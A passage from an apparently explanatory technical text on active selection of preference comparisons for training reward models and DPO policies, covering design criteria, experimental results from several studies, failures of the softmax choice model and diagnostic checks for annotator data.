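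No quantitative study has tested the method with people, so it isn't known how many answers, if any, it would save a real user. GPT-4.1-mini followed a written description of a style, and the features came from text embeddings, so a model linear in those features had a good chance of fitting its choices. A person's taste may be harder to put into words and less consistent from one question to the next. People may also tire well before their 300th choice. A useful study would give each participant both kinds of question, test the predictions on a shared set of images, and record how accuracy rises with the number of answers.

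## Using the method with language models

The calculations so far took each option's features as given. A reward model built on a language model computes its features with a neural network, and training can change them. Developers therefore apply the information matrix to a simplified version of the model, and only experiments can show whether comparisons chosen this way are better than random ones.

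### What stands in for the features

The simplest choice is to hold the network fixed and use the output of its last hidden layer as x, so the formula for I(S) applies unchanged. Zhao and Jun freeze Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and train only the weights on its output. Shen and colleagues also start from fixed embeddings of each prompt and response, but they feed these into a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units and use the last of these layers as x. They suspect this works because the reward is already close to linear in a language model's embeddings.

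The alternative is to use the gradient of the reward with respect to all the trainable weights, which can pick up differences that the last layer misses. Suppose the last layer currently represents correctness but not politeness. B and C then have the same features, so "B or C?" gets a score of zero and the developer never asks it, although the answers would show that people care about politeness. The gradients for the earlier layers usually differ between B and C, so the question would still get a positive score. *ActiveDPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods with theoretical guarantees either assume a linear reward or don't use the language model itself to choose the data.

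But full gradients are very long. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 11 gigabytes, and the information matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. A last layer with 4,096 outputs, the size that Liu and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, gives a matrix with 17 million entries, which fits easily in memory. A developer who wants to keep long gradients can use the identity for det(M + UUᵀ) given earlier. For n pairs, this requires only the inner products between their gradient differences, which form an n × n matrix.

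Even when the matrix fits in memory, the model may have more weights than the comparisons can determine. With 4,096 weights, the answers to 2,000 pairs can determine at most 2,000 of them, and the penalty alone fixes the rest. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) define their criterion with gradients, but in their largest experiment they replace these with last-layer features and reduce them to 128 numbers by principal component analysis. With 128 weights, 2,000 answers would provide about 16 per weight. The reduction keeps the directions in which responses vary most, but people may care about directions it discards. For example, a single wrong number can ruin a response while barely changing its embedding.

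### When training changes the features

Retraining after each round changes the last layer's outputs, so information calculated from the old features no longer matches the new ones. Suppose the developer has asked "A or C?" 40 times and "B or C?" five times, and retraining happens to swap the two features. The old matrix would then wrongly indicate that politeness is well known and correctness is not, and the developer would go back to asking "A or C?".

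To fix this, developers can store the comparisons and recompute their features with the new network before computing M. This takes little time when they train only a small network on top of fixed embeddings. When they train the whole language model, they have to rerun it on every response that people have already compared.

Even with up-to-date features, M⁻¹ covers only the uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It treats the features as known, although the network learned them from the same few answers, so it understates the error in the reward. Liu and colleagues caution that the quality of such local approximations for deep networks has not been studied enough.

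### One labelling round

A round in the style of Shen and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random and sample several responses to each.
2. Form candidate pairs, and keep a random subset if there are too many.
3. Run the current reward model on every response to get its features and reward.
4. Compute the choice probabilities and, from the comparisons already answered, the matrix M.
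5. Select a batch and send it to annotators.
6. Add the answers to the data, retrain the whole reward model and test it on separate prompts.

Each round of the experiments started with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which gives 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The program kept 20,000 of these pairs as candidates and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes on a graphics processor, far less time than people would need to answer one batch. No reward model exists before the first round, so that round can assume equal choice probabilities or use a random batch.

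### Eight selection rules and simulated annotators

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules. Two used the D-criterion, one applied to the new batch alone and the other also counting the information from earlier answers. Three others were entropy sampling, the largest predicted reward gap and the determinant without choice probabilities. Two more were a coreset method, which selects a small subset that gives nearly the same fit as the whole pool, and BatchBALD, which selects batches by mutual information and requires a Bayesian network. The eighth rule appears to have been random selection.

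The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and the responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. Existing "golden" reward models took the place of annotators. After each round, the researchers measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and the golden reward of the response it ranked first. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

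Both versions of the D-criterion did better than the other rules on both datasets, and their results varied less between runs. They improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, whereas batch size had no clear effect on the other rules. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the network made little difference.

These results support the D-criterion for last-layer features, at least when the labels come from a single consistent reward. The golden reward models supplied both the labels and the standard for the best-response test. Real annotators disagree, and developers have no golden reward to compare with.

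### Does the batch rule ignore overlap?

Shen and colleagues don't select a batch greedily. They give each candidate i a weight w_i, which is 1 if the batch includes it and 0 otherwise, and approximate the determinant by a linear function of these weights around the point where every weight is 1. The derivative with respect to w_i is

det M_pool · p(1 − p) zᵀM_pool⁻¹z,

where M_pool is the information from asking every question in the pool. The batch then consists of the candidates with the largest derivatives.

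A candidate's score depends on the pool but not on the rest of the batch, so the rule ignores overlap within the batch. Suppose the pool contains ten copies each of "A or B?", "A or C?" and "B or C?". At the true weights of the running example, their scores without the common factor det M_pool are 0.070, 0.062 and 0.068. The rule would fill a batch of ten with copies of "A or B?", as separate scoring did before.

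The rule does correct for overlap within the pool. If the pool has 20 copies of "A or B?" and five of each of the others, the score of "A or B?" drops to 0.045, while "A or C?" scores 0.102 and "B or C?" scores 0.117. The batch then contains five copies of each of the last two questions and is 82% as efficient as the best batch of ten. Shen and colleagues also mention drawing candidates at random in proportion to their scores, which would give a reasonable mix on average in both examples.

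Earlier answers hardly affect the scores either, because the pool is much larger than the set of earlier answers. For the developer with 40 answers to "A or C?" and five to "B or C?", one more answer to "B or C?" increases log det M about seven times as much as one more to "A or C?". But with a pool of 1,000 copies of each of the three pairs, the linearized score for "B or C?" is only 11% higher. If the version that counts earlier answers used the same linearization, this could explain why the two versions of the D-criterion performed so similarly.

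The approximation was largely unnecessary. With 64 features and 20,000 candidates, greedy selection of 500 pairs takes about 640 million multiplications, a trivial amount for a modern computer. Shen and colleagues don't report a test of greedy selection, so their results may understate how well the D-criterion can perform.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with pairs whose two responses could answer different prompts. This raised the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 12.5 million. (The paper gives about 25 million, which counts each pair twice.) In most cases the reward models then needed fewer labels to reach the same quality, whichever rule selected the pairs, and entropy sampling improved most.

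One likely reason is that pairs with nearly equal rewards are more useful in the wider pool. Two such responses to the same prompt may be nearly identical, whereas responses to different prompts usually differ in many ways. Entropy sampling ignores these differences, so it should benefit most from the wider pool.

These questions are easier in the simulation than they would be for people. A golden reward model scores all responses on one scale, even if its own training left the gaps between prompts partly arbitrary. A new reward model can learn these gaps from simulated labels even if they don't reflect human judgments. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a single reward for all prompts, and suggest that this assumption is most plausible when prompts are similar, for example when they differ by a word that doesn't change the meaning.

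### Choosing pairs for their effect on the policy

A reward model is usually only a step towards a better policy, and some errors in the reward barely affect the policy. Han and colleagues therefore choose pairs based on the loss they expect in the policy after training with DPO. They generate many responses per prompt from the reference policy and select all the pairs before collecting any preference labels.

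The criterion follows from the penalized objective. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π minus the penalty, and let π* be the best policy. Since the reward equals τ log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, substituting it into J gives

J(π*) − J(π) = τ · KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL(π ‖ π*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π*(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

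Let θ now stand for the policy's parameters and Δ for the error in them after training. When Δ is small, the divergence is about ½ΔᵀCΔ, where C is the Fisher information of the policy. For a softmax policy with linear logits, C has the same form as I(S), with the policy's probabilities in place of a person's choice probabilities, averaged over prompts. The covariance of Δ is about M⁻¹, so the expected loss is about

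(τ/2) tr(C M⁻¹).

This is the V-criterion, applied to the predictions that determine what the policy does.

Han and colleagues use a simpler matrix than M. Let g be the gradient of the difference between two responses' implied rewards, τ log(π/π_ref), and let W be the average of ggᵀ over the selected pairs. They minimize tr(C W⁻¹), with both matrices calculated at the reference policy, where DPO starts. Every implied reward is zero there, so every plug-in probability p is 1/2. The factors p(1 − p) are therefore all equal, and leaving them out does not change which pairs are selected. However, like other designs that assume evenly matched options, this one favours extreme pairs too strongly.

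The running example shows how the aim changes the design. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time, and τ = 1. The best policy then produces A 59.5% of the time, B 39.7% and C 0.8%. The table compares the best pair designs for each aim, using the true choice probabilities and 100 answers:

| Aim | Share of "A or B?", "A or C?", "B or C?" | Standard error of A − B | Standard error of A − C | Expected loss of the policy |
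|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate weights (D-criterion) | 37%, 28%, 35% | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.0102 |
| Good policy | 81%, 9%, 10% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.0069 |

The D-optimal design would need about 1.5 times as many answers as the other design to reach the same expected loss. The other design leaves the correctness weight much less certain, but this matters little because the policy rarely produces C. If the fit overestimates C's reward by one standard error, C's share rises only from 0.8% to about 1.4%.

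This argument weakens when the penalty is small. An error of 0.5 in a reward difference multiplies the odds between the two responses by 1.6 if τ = 1, but by about 150 if τ = 0.1, which Han and colleagues use in one experiment. The small-error approximation then fails, and a rare response with an overestimated reward can receive most of the policy's probability.

### What the bounds guarantee

Han and colleagues prove that, with enough answers n, the loss of the DPO policy is with high probability at most a constant times tr(C W⁻¹)/n. They also prove that any method of learning from the same comparisons has a loss of at least another constant times this quantity, on average over a prior for the true parameters. The trace is therefore a sensible criterion, but the two constants can differ greatly. The proofs use a lower bound on the policy's information that is proportional to (e^(−2α)/K)²,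 where K is the number of candidate responses and α is the largest size of a logit. For K = 8 and α = 3, this factor is about one ten-millionth.

The upper bound also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy and that n exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. The largest model in the experiments has 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than 100,000 labels, so the theorem gives little direct information about it. A separate result bounds how much is lost by using the reference policy in place of the best one, and this loss grows with the distance between the two.

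### Results on film reviews and dialogues

In simulations that matched the theory, the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as one based on the true parameters, and better than choosing pairs uniformly. Drawing responses from the reference policy did worst, even though it concentrates on the responses the policy produces most often. A likely reason is that low-probability responses appeared in too few comparisons.

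The first language-model experiment used GPT-2-large to write film reviews based on the IMDb dataset, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one task, run 30 times, the program selected 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and the baseline used the first 175 prompts. In another, run 80 times, the program selected one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the baseline used the first two responses. Both baselines amount to random choices because the program sampled the prompts and responses at random. In both tasks, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy than the baseline did.

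The second experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The candidates were 160,800 pairs that people had already labelled, and the design selected a subset within a fixed budget, such as 80,400 or 96,480 pairs. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses that annotators had preferred. Training on the selected pairs led to a higher win rate than the baseline at each reported budget and at all three sampling temperatures.

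A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the consistency across settings is stronger evidence than any single difference. The baseline took the first pairs in the dataset. If their order reflects how Anthropic collected them, the first half may be less varied than a random half, in which case part of the gain would come from using more varied pairs. Neither language-model experiment compared the trace criterion with the D-criterion, so they don't show whether choosing comparisons to improve the policy helps more than choosing them to estimate the weights accurately.

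### Tests on existing human labels

Zhao and Jun also used human labels from the Anthropic dialogues, and compared more rules. Their own rule favours pairs whose confidence interval for the reward difference extends furthest past zero. The five baselines were random selection, entropy sampling, choosing the pair with the widest interval, the D-criterion, and a rule that goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose preference isn't yet clear. They selected pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

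Their rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than all five baselines. The D-criterion did well early on but then improved slowly, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun explain the D-criterion's results by saying that their version doesn't use the labels. But their formula for it contains the estimated choice probabilities, which depend on the labels, so either the explanation or the formula doesn't match what they ran.

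They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. Their rule again did best on average, but its lead over the D-criterion was small, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

All these tests used their simple greedy rule. They also propose a more elaborate algorithm with a proven limit on the number of labels, but its warm-up stage alone would need more than 800 million labels for 768 features. They tested a practical version on simulated data with 15 features, starting with only five labels per feature. This version settled more of the preferences than any baseline. Entropy sampling did much worse than the other rules in this test because the closest pairs all shared one direction, so it left the other directions almost unexplored.

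Branislav Kveton and colleagues adapted the D-criterion to DPO in *Active learning for direct preference optimization* (2025). According to Zhao and Jun, Kveton's group proves a worst-case bound on the error of the estimated reward differences and rewrites the criterion to avoid computing a determinant for each candidate. Han and colleagues write that the method can also select a subset of pairs that already have labels. This saves training time but not labelling costs.

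### When random selection did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses throughout training. Their selection method first picks the prompts with the most varied responses, as measured by the policy's entropy, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on data for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

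When a strong reward model was the judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained with either method beat its pre-DPO version in about 50% to 60% of comparisons, and the difference between the methods was not significant. With a weak judge, win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points, so a high win rate didn't mean a better model. Selection made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model take about 20 times as long.

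The method helped prevent collapses in one model. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the weak judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs (standard deviation 14.1 between runs) and 0.4 points with selected pairs. The effect was much smaller for the other models and didn't lead to higher win rates.

This is good evidence against that method, but not against the D-criterion, which Oh and colleagues didn't test. The method may have done poorly because its second step, the largest-gap rule, tends to select uninformative questions. Oh and colleagues suggest another explanation, which would affect any selection rule. Pretraining may already give models most of what they need, so that almost any varied set of pairs steers them well enough. The study included only models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

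### How the studies compare

| Study | Rule of interest | Baselines | Labels from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | D-criterion | Six other rules | Reward models | Better and more stable |
| Han and colleagues, film reviews | Trace criterion | First prompts or responses | Sentiment classifier | Better |
| Han and colleagues, dialogues | Trace criterion | First pairs in the dataset | People, in an existing dataset | Better |
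| Zhao and Jun, dialogues | Interval furthest past zero | Five other rules | People, in an existing dataset | Better, with a small lead over the D-criterion when picking responses |
| Oh and colleagues | Entropy, then largest gap | Random selection | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent benefit |

The studies with positive results compare quality at equal numbers of labels or plot it as labels accumulate. None gives a general figure for the share of labels a developer would save. Such a figure would depend on the target quality, because a selection rule can beat its baseline after 500 labels but only match it after 5,000.

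No study collected new answers from people to the questions its rule selected. The existing human labels are more realistic than simulated ones, but each pair has one fixed answer, and someone else chose the pairs. In a new project, a developer could generate far more varied responses, which might increase the gain from selection. The selected questions might also be harder for people to answer, which can't be determined from fixed labels.

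### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in consistency, so a developer can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which annotator j prefers the first response with probability σ(β_j θᵀz), where a larger β_j means more consistent answers. If the developer knows β_j, one answer gives the information

β_j² p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

When two options have equal reward, an annotator with β = 2 therefore gives four times as much information as one with β = 1. For "A or C?", the ratio drops to 1.9. At a reward gap of 2.4, it is only 0.4, because the more consistent annotator's answer is almost certain in advance. The more consistent annotators should therefore get the comparisons with small reward gaps.

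*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the D-criterion to choose the conversation and annotator together, selecting the pair that raises the determinant most. It keeps the choice probabilities in the matrix and notes that designs based on the sum of zzᵀ are not guaranteed to be optimal. The developer has to estimate each β_j from the answers. An annotator with unusual but firm preferences can look inconsistent in this model, so the rule may stop selecting people whose views differ from the majority's.

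## When people do not choose as the model says, and how to check

The information matrix measures how precisely the answers would determine θ if people chose with the model's probabilities. If they don't, more answers bring the estimate closer to a value that may describe nobody's preferences, while the calculated standard error keeps shrinking.

### Near-copies among the options

Suppose a developer adds B′, a reworded copy of B, to the question "A or B?". Under the softmax rule, A's probability falls from 3/5 to 3/7. But people who see B and B′ as the same reply will still pick A 3/5 of the time and split the rest between the copies. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *RLHF and IIA*, using guesses at a person's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, adding "feline" to the list lowers the share of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3 under the model, even though dogs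 are as popular as before.

In the example with B′, people pick A three times as often as B, so fitting the model to the three-way answers gives a reward difference of ln 3, or 1.10, instead of the correct 0.41. After 1,000 answers, the calculated standard error is 0.065, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 1.23 and the correct value is more than ten standard errors from the estimate.

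Enough copies can reverse the order of the rewards. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on questions that each offered one short response from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. The reward model gave the GPT-3.5 responses higher scores on test data, even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. This can happen if people see the three GPT-4 responses as equivalent and split their choices evenly among them. If 70% prefer GPT-4's responses, each of the three gets about 23% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 response gets 30%.

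Economists usually test for this problem with a method that Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published in 1984. They drop some options, along with the answers of people who chose them, and refit the model. If the odds between the remaining options don't depend on the dropped ones, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. But in the example this test would find no difference, because A still has three times as many votes as B without the people who chose B′, so the refit gives 1.10 again.

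A better test is to show the smaller set to other people. Suppose 200 people see A, B and B′ and split 120, 40 and 40, while another 200 see only A and B and split 120 and 80. The two estimates are 1.10 and 0.41, each with a standard error of 0.14. Their difference is 3.4 times its standard error, which is strong evidence against the model.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that a general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of options. Developers can't collect enough answers to detect every possible violation, so they have to test for the ones they suspect, starting with those caused by near-copies. They can also remove near-copies from each set or ask only about pairs, where Xu and colleagues find the flaw much less pronounced.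 In the running example, using only pairs requires 1.3 to 1.6 times as many answers.

### Differences between people

Pooling the answers of people with different weights makes the estimated differences in reward too small. Suppose half of the annotators ignore correctness, so they pick A over C 50% of the time, and the other half have a correctness weight of ln 9 and pick A 90% of the time. The average weight is 1.10, but people pick A 70% of the time overall, which gives an estimate of 0.85. If the developer instead shows replies that differ by two correct statements, the estimate falls to 0.53 per statement, because the annotators who care about correctness pick the more correct reply almost 100% of the time and the others still pick it 50% of the time.

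Averaging can also hide disagreement among annotators. If half of them like a chatty tone and half dislike it equally strongly, the pooled weight on chattiness is zero, which describes neither group.

Sometimes no set of rewards fits the pooled answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1 and the third 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but the group prefers response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each by two to one. If the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal, so the model predicts 50% for pairs that split 67 to 33.

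One remedy is to give different people different weights. Liu and colleagues describe a reward vᵀΘx, where v contains facts about the annotator and Θ is a matrix of coefficients. With five such facts and 768 features, Θ has 3,840 entries. Restricting it to rank two leaves 1,542 free parameters, still about twice as many as a single θ has. More data can show that groups disagree, but the developer still has to decide whether to train on the average, on one group or on each user separately.

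### Hard questions and divided attention

The softmax model already allows for more mistakes on close questions. It fails if people also guess, or if they become less consistent when a question is hard or comes late in a long session. Suppose annotators answer 10% of questions at random. The table shows what happens if the developer still fits the softmax model. The last column is the true information about the reward gap divided by the information the softmax model calculates at the true gap.

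| Favourite wins without guessing | Favourite wins with guessing | True gap | Fitted gap | Share of calculated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 80% |
| 92% | 88% | 2.40 | 1.95 | 57% |
| 99% | 94% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 14% |

Guessing causes the most harm on questions with a clear favourite, because a few random answers look like evidence of a much smaller reward gap. It also lowers the most informative reward gap from 2.4 to about 2.0 when the developer can choose the size of a feature difference.

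Some selection rules make questions harder than necessary. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies *volume removal*, a popular rule in robotics that favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. It proves that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule. A robot using the rule might ask whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The paper also compares volume removal with choosing questions by mutual information.

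Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the mutual-information questions as significantly easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. This is good evidence against asking people to compare near-identical options, which the D-criterion also avoids. But the study didn't measure how often people contradicted themselves.

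People may not be able to answer the questions that the D-criterion ranks highest, in which two very different options are about equally good. Weighing five correct statements against a much more polite tone may be difficult, even though the options are easy to tell apart. If people are half as consistent on such a question as the model assumes, it gives only a quarter of the calculated information. Bıyık and colleagues propose a penalty that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, but they tested it only in simulation.

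They also let people answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers in simulation. In their model, a person gives this answer when the perceived difference is below a threshold δ. With δ = 1 and equal rewards, people would give it 46% of the time, and the information about the reward gap would rise from 0.25 to 0.29 if δ is known. If δ is unknown, the developer has to estimate it too.

People may also overlook some features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by multiplying each feature's weight by a number for how much attention the feature gets. Answers alone don't distinguish a feature people ignore from one they don't care about, so the method uses earlier demonstrations to find the features a person neglected. The robot then asks about those features and tells the person to focus on them. In a user study, the targeted questions and the instruction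 each significantly improved the estimated reward.

Telling people to judge on only one feature can backfire if they don't do it, because the model is fitted as if they had ignored everything else. Suppose a developer asks people to judge replies A and B only on politeness. They should pick B two times out of three. If they still consider correctness, they pick B only 40% of the time, and the estimated politeness weight is −0.41 instead of 0.69. Asking them to compare B and C avoids this risk because those replies differ only in politeness.

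### Rewards that the features cannot represent

A linear reward can also have the wrong shape. Suppose people value the first correct statement in a reply at 1.10, and the next four together at another 1.10. They prefer a reply with one correct statement to a reply with none 75% of the time, and a reply with five to a reply with none 90% of the time. A linear fit to the first comparison alone gives 1.10 per statement, and a fit to the second alone gives 0.44. If the developer requests both equally often, the fit gives 0.50 and predicts 62% and 93%. It is closer on the second comparison because larger feature differences have more influence on the fit.

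An additional feature, such as whether the reply contains any correct statement, would solve the problem, with one more weight to estimate. But the developer first has to notice the problem. For a linear reward with a single feature, the most informative design repeats one size of difference, so the developer can't tell from the answers whether the reward is curved. To find out, the developer has to include smaller and larger differences that the information rule would reject.

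### Standard errors for a wrong model

Even if the model is wrong, it is usually possible to calculate how much the estimate would vary in repeated studies. Let θ* be the value that the estimate approaches as answers accumulate. At θ*, the total score s has mean zero under people's actual choice probabilities. Let H be minus the mean Hessian of the log-likelihood at θ*. For a linear reward, this is the total information calculated with the fitted probabilities. As with a correct model, θ̂ − θ* is about H⁻¹s, so if G is the actual covariance of s, the covariance of the estimate is about

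H⁻¹GH⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance*, and the variance of the fit to split rankings has the same form. If the model is correct, G = H and the formula reduces to the inverse information used so far.

Wrong probabilities alone may change the result only slightly. In the example with one and five correct statements, the usual standard error is too small by about 10%. Correlated answers from the same person can matter much more. Suppose 50 annotators, half of whom ignore correctness as before, each judge 20 different pairs with the same feature difference as A and C. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.069 for the pooled weight, but the correct value is 0.148. The 1,000 answers estimate the weight about as precisely as 217 answers from different people would.

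To estimate G, the developer adds the scores of each annotator's answers, multiplies each total by its transpose, and sums the resulting matrices. This requires a record of who gave which answer, and enough annotators. With 50 annotators, the estimated G has rank at most 50, so it can't describe the errors in 768 weights jointly, but it can still give rough standard errors for a few chosen reward differences.

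The sandwich covariance describes the scatter of the estimate around θ*, not the distance between θ* and the value the developer wants. If every annotator answers only once, the usual standard error for the pooled weight is correct, but the pooled weight is still 0.85 instead of 1.10. The corrected interval in the example with B′ is also as narrow and as wrong as the uncorrected one.

### How selection changes the estimate

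For pairs, suppose the developer asks n_z questions with feature difference z and people choose the first option with probability P_z. Then θ* solves

Σ n_z (P_z − σ(θ*ᵀz)) z = 0.

If the model is right, every bracket is zero at the true weights, and the numbers n_z affect only the precision of the estimate. If the model is wrong, some brackets are not zero at θ*, and the terms sum to zero only because they cancel. A selection rule that changes the numbers n_z then generally changes θ* as well as the precision with which the developer estimates it.

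Munos and colleagues prove a version of this for the case in which each response has its own reward and both responses in a pair come from the same policy. The fitted Bradley–Terry model then reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response. If the model's predicted win rate is wrong for some pair, sampling the same responses with different frequencies changes the fitted rewards.

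The effect can change which response ranks first. In their example with three people, a developer who asks only "1 or 2?" and "2 or 3?" finds that response 1 is best and leads response 3 by 1.39. With 1,000 independent answers to each question, the standard error of that lead is 0.09. The model predicts that 80% of people prefer 1 to 3, but two thirds prefer 3. If the developer asks "2 or 3?" and "3 or 1?" instead, response 2 ranks first. Both designs are chains, the kind that is D-optimal when rewards are far apart. The model fits the answers from a chain perfectly because there is no extra question to test it against.

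*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows a similar reversal in a simulation. A policy trained with RLHF on preferences between two options almost always chose the majority's favourite. When the training data also included a third option, the resulting policy almost always chose the other of the original two.

Developers can correct for selection if they know how likely each question was to be asked. They first decide which mix of questions the fit should represent, then weight each answer by the question's share in that mix divided by its share in the data. This weighting makes the estimate less precise. If developers used the 81%, 9% and 10% split that suited policy training in the earlier example, but want the fit to represent all three pairs equally, 100 weighted answers give roughly as much precision as 40 unweighted ones. The correction fails for any question that the selection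 rule could never have picked.

### Methods that do not assume softmax choices

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. It can represent cycles, and with enough data and a flexible network its predictions depend little on which pairs people compared. They then search for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which for the cycle above produces each response a third of the time. But responses no longer have individual scores, so comparing eight candidates with each other takes 28 predictions instead of eight scores.

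Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, rank language models without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. They first estimate the probability of each answer for every prompt and pair of models, which any machine learning method can do. From these probabilities they calculate scores, such as each model's average win rate or the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit the log-odds of all pairs. They then correct the scores using the differences between actual and predicted answers, giving more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be selected.

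In simulations, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores in 85% to 97% of runs, compared with 5% to 20% for uncorrected intervals. An estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model had the smallest error when that model was correct, so avoiding the assumption reduces precision somewhat. The more general estimator did better when the model was wrong.

Their method asks about each pair with a probability proportional to √(v/c), where c is the cost of a label and v measures how much the noise in that pair's answers adds to the variance of the scores. This minimizes the summed variance of the scores for a given budget. The probability also has a fixed minimum, so no pair disappears from the data.

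The rule allocates labels very differently for different scores. For average win rates, v is proportional to p(1 − p), so a pair that one model wins 99% of the time gets a fifth as many labels as a toss-up. For Bradley–Terry scores, v is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so the same pair gets five times as many labels as a toss-up, ignoring the limits on the probabilities. This is because the log-odds of a one-sided pair are hard to estimate, and without the softmax assumption the developer can't infer them from other pairs.

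Frauen and colleagues compared this rule with random labelling in 50 simulated runs with a budget of 2,000. The rule's average squared error was 8% lower for win rates, 4% lower for Bradley–Terry scores and 15% lower for a third score. The confidence intervals overlap widely in all three cases, so the experiment shows at most a small gain. The method also ranks a fixed list of models, whereas a reward model has to score new responses.

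Any method that gives up the softmax formula also loses information about the size of reward differences. Wang and colleagues prove that if the function linking reward gaps to choice probabilities is unknown, it can be impossible to tell even which of two policies is better. For example, one policy might always give the middle-ranked of three responses, while the other gives the best or the worst with equal probability. The ranking of the responses doesn't determine which policy has the higher average reward.

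### Checks to run

A developer can find many of these problems by choosing some of the comparisons at random from the kinds the reward model will be used to judge. Suppose 400 of 2,000 questions are random. In the cycle example, about 133 of them would compare responses 1 and 3, and people would choose response 1 around 33% of the time instead of the predicted 80%. If a random answer gives half as much information as a selected one, including the 400 random questions reduces the total information by 10%, the equivalent of 200 selected answers.

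*Repeated questions* help separate disagreement between people from noise within each person. In the example where half the annotators ignore correctness, one person's two answers to "A or C?" agree 66% of the time, while answers from two different people agree 58% of the time. Under a single θ with independent noise, the two figures would be the same. Detecting a difference this small takes about 600 pairs of answers of each kind. People may remember their first answer, so the repeat should come much later. Swapping the order of the options shows whether people favour the one they see first.

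*Calibration* compares predicted choice rates with actual ones. The developer groups the random questions by predicted probability and checks, for example, whether people choose the favourite about 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%. With 100 answers in a group, an actual rate of 68% would be three standard errors too low. A shortfall mainly among near-certain predictions suggests that some answers are guesses. Repeating the check separately for large and small feature differences, for early and late questions in a session, and for sets with and without near-copies can reveal errors in opposite directions that cancel in the overall figures.

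The last check compares *predicted and observed error*. The developer splits the annotators into two random halves, fits the model to each, and compares the estimated reward differences. For the 50 annotators above, the usual formula predicts that the two estimates of the correctness weight will differ by about 0.14, but they typically differ by about 0.30. A single split is too noisy, so the developer should average over many reward differences or repeatedly resample whole annotators. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference with adaptive questions and varied annotators as largely an open problem, so an empirical check like this is more useful than another formula. However, the check can't detect an error that both halves share. For example, if everyone sees A, B and B′, both halves will wrongly put the difference between A and B close to 1.10.
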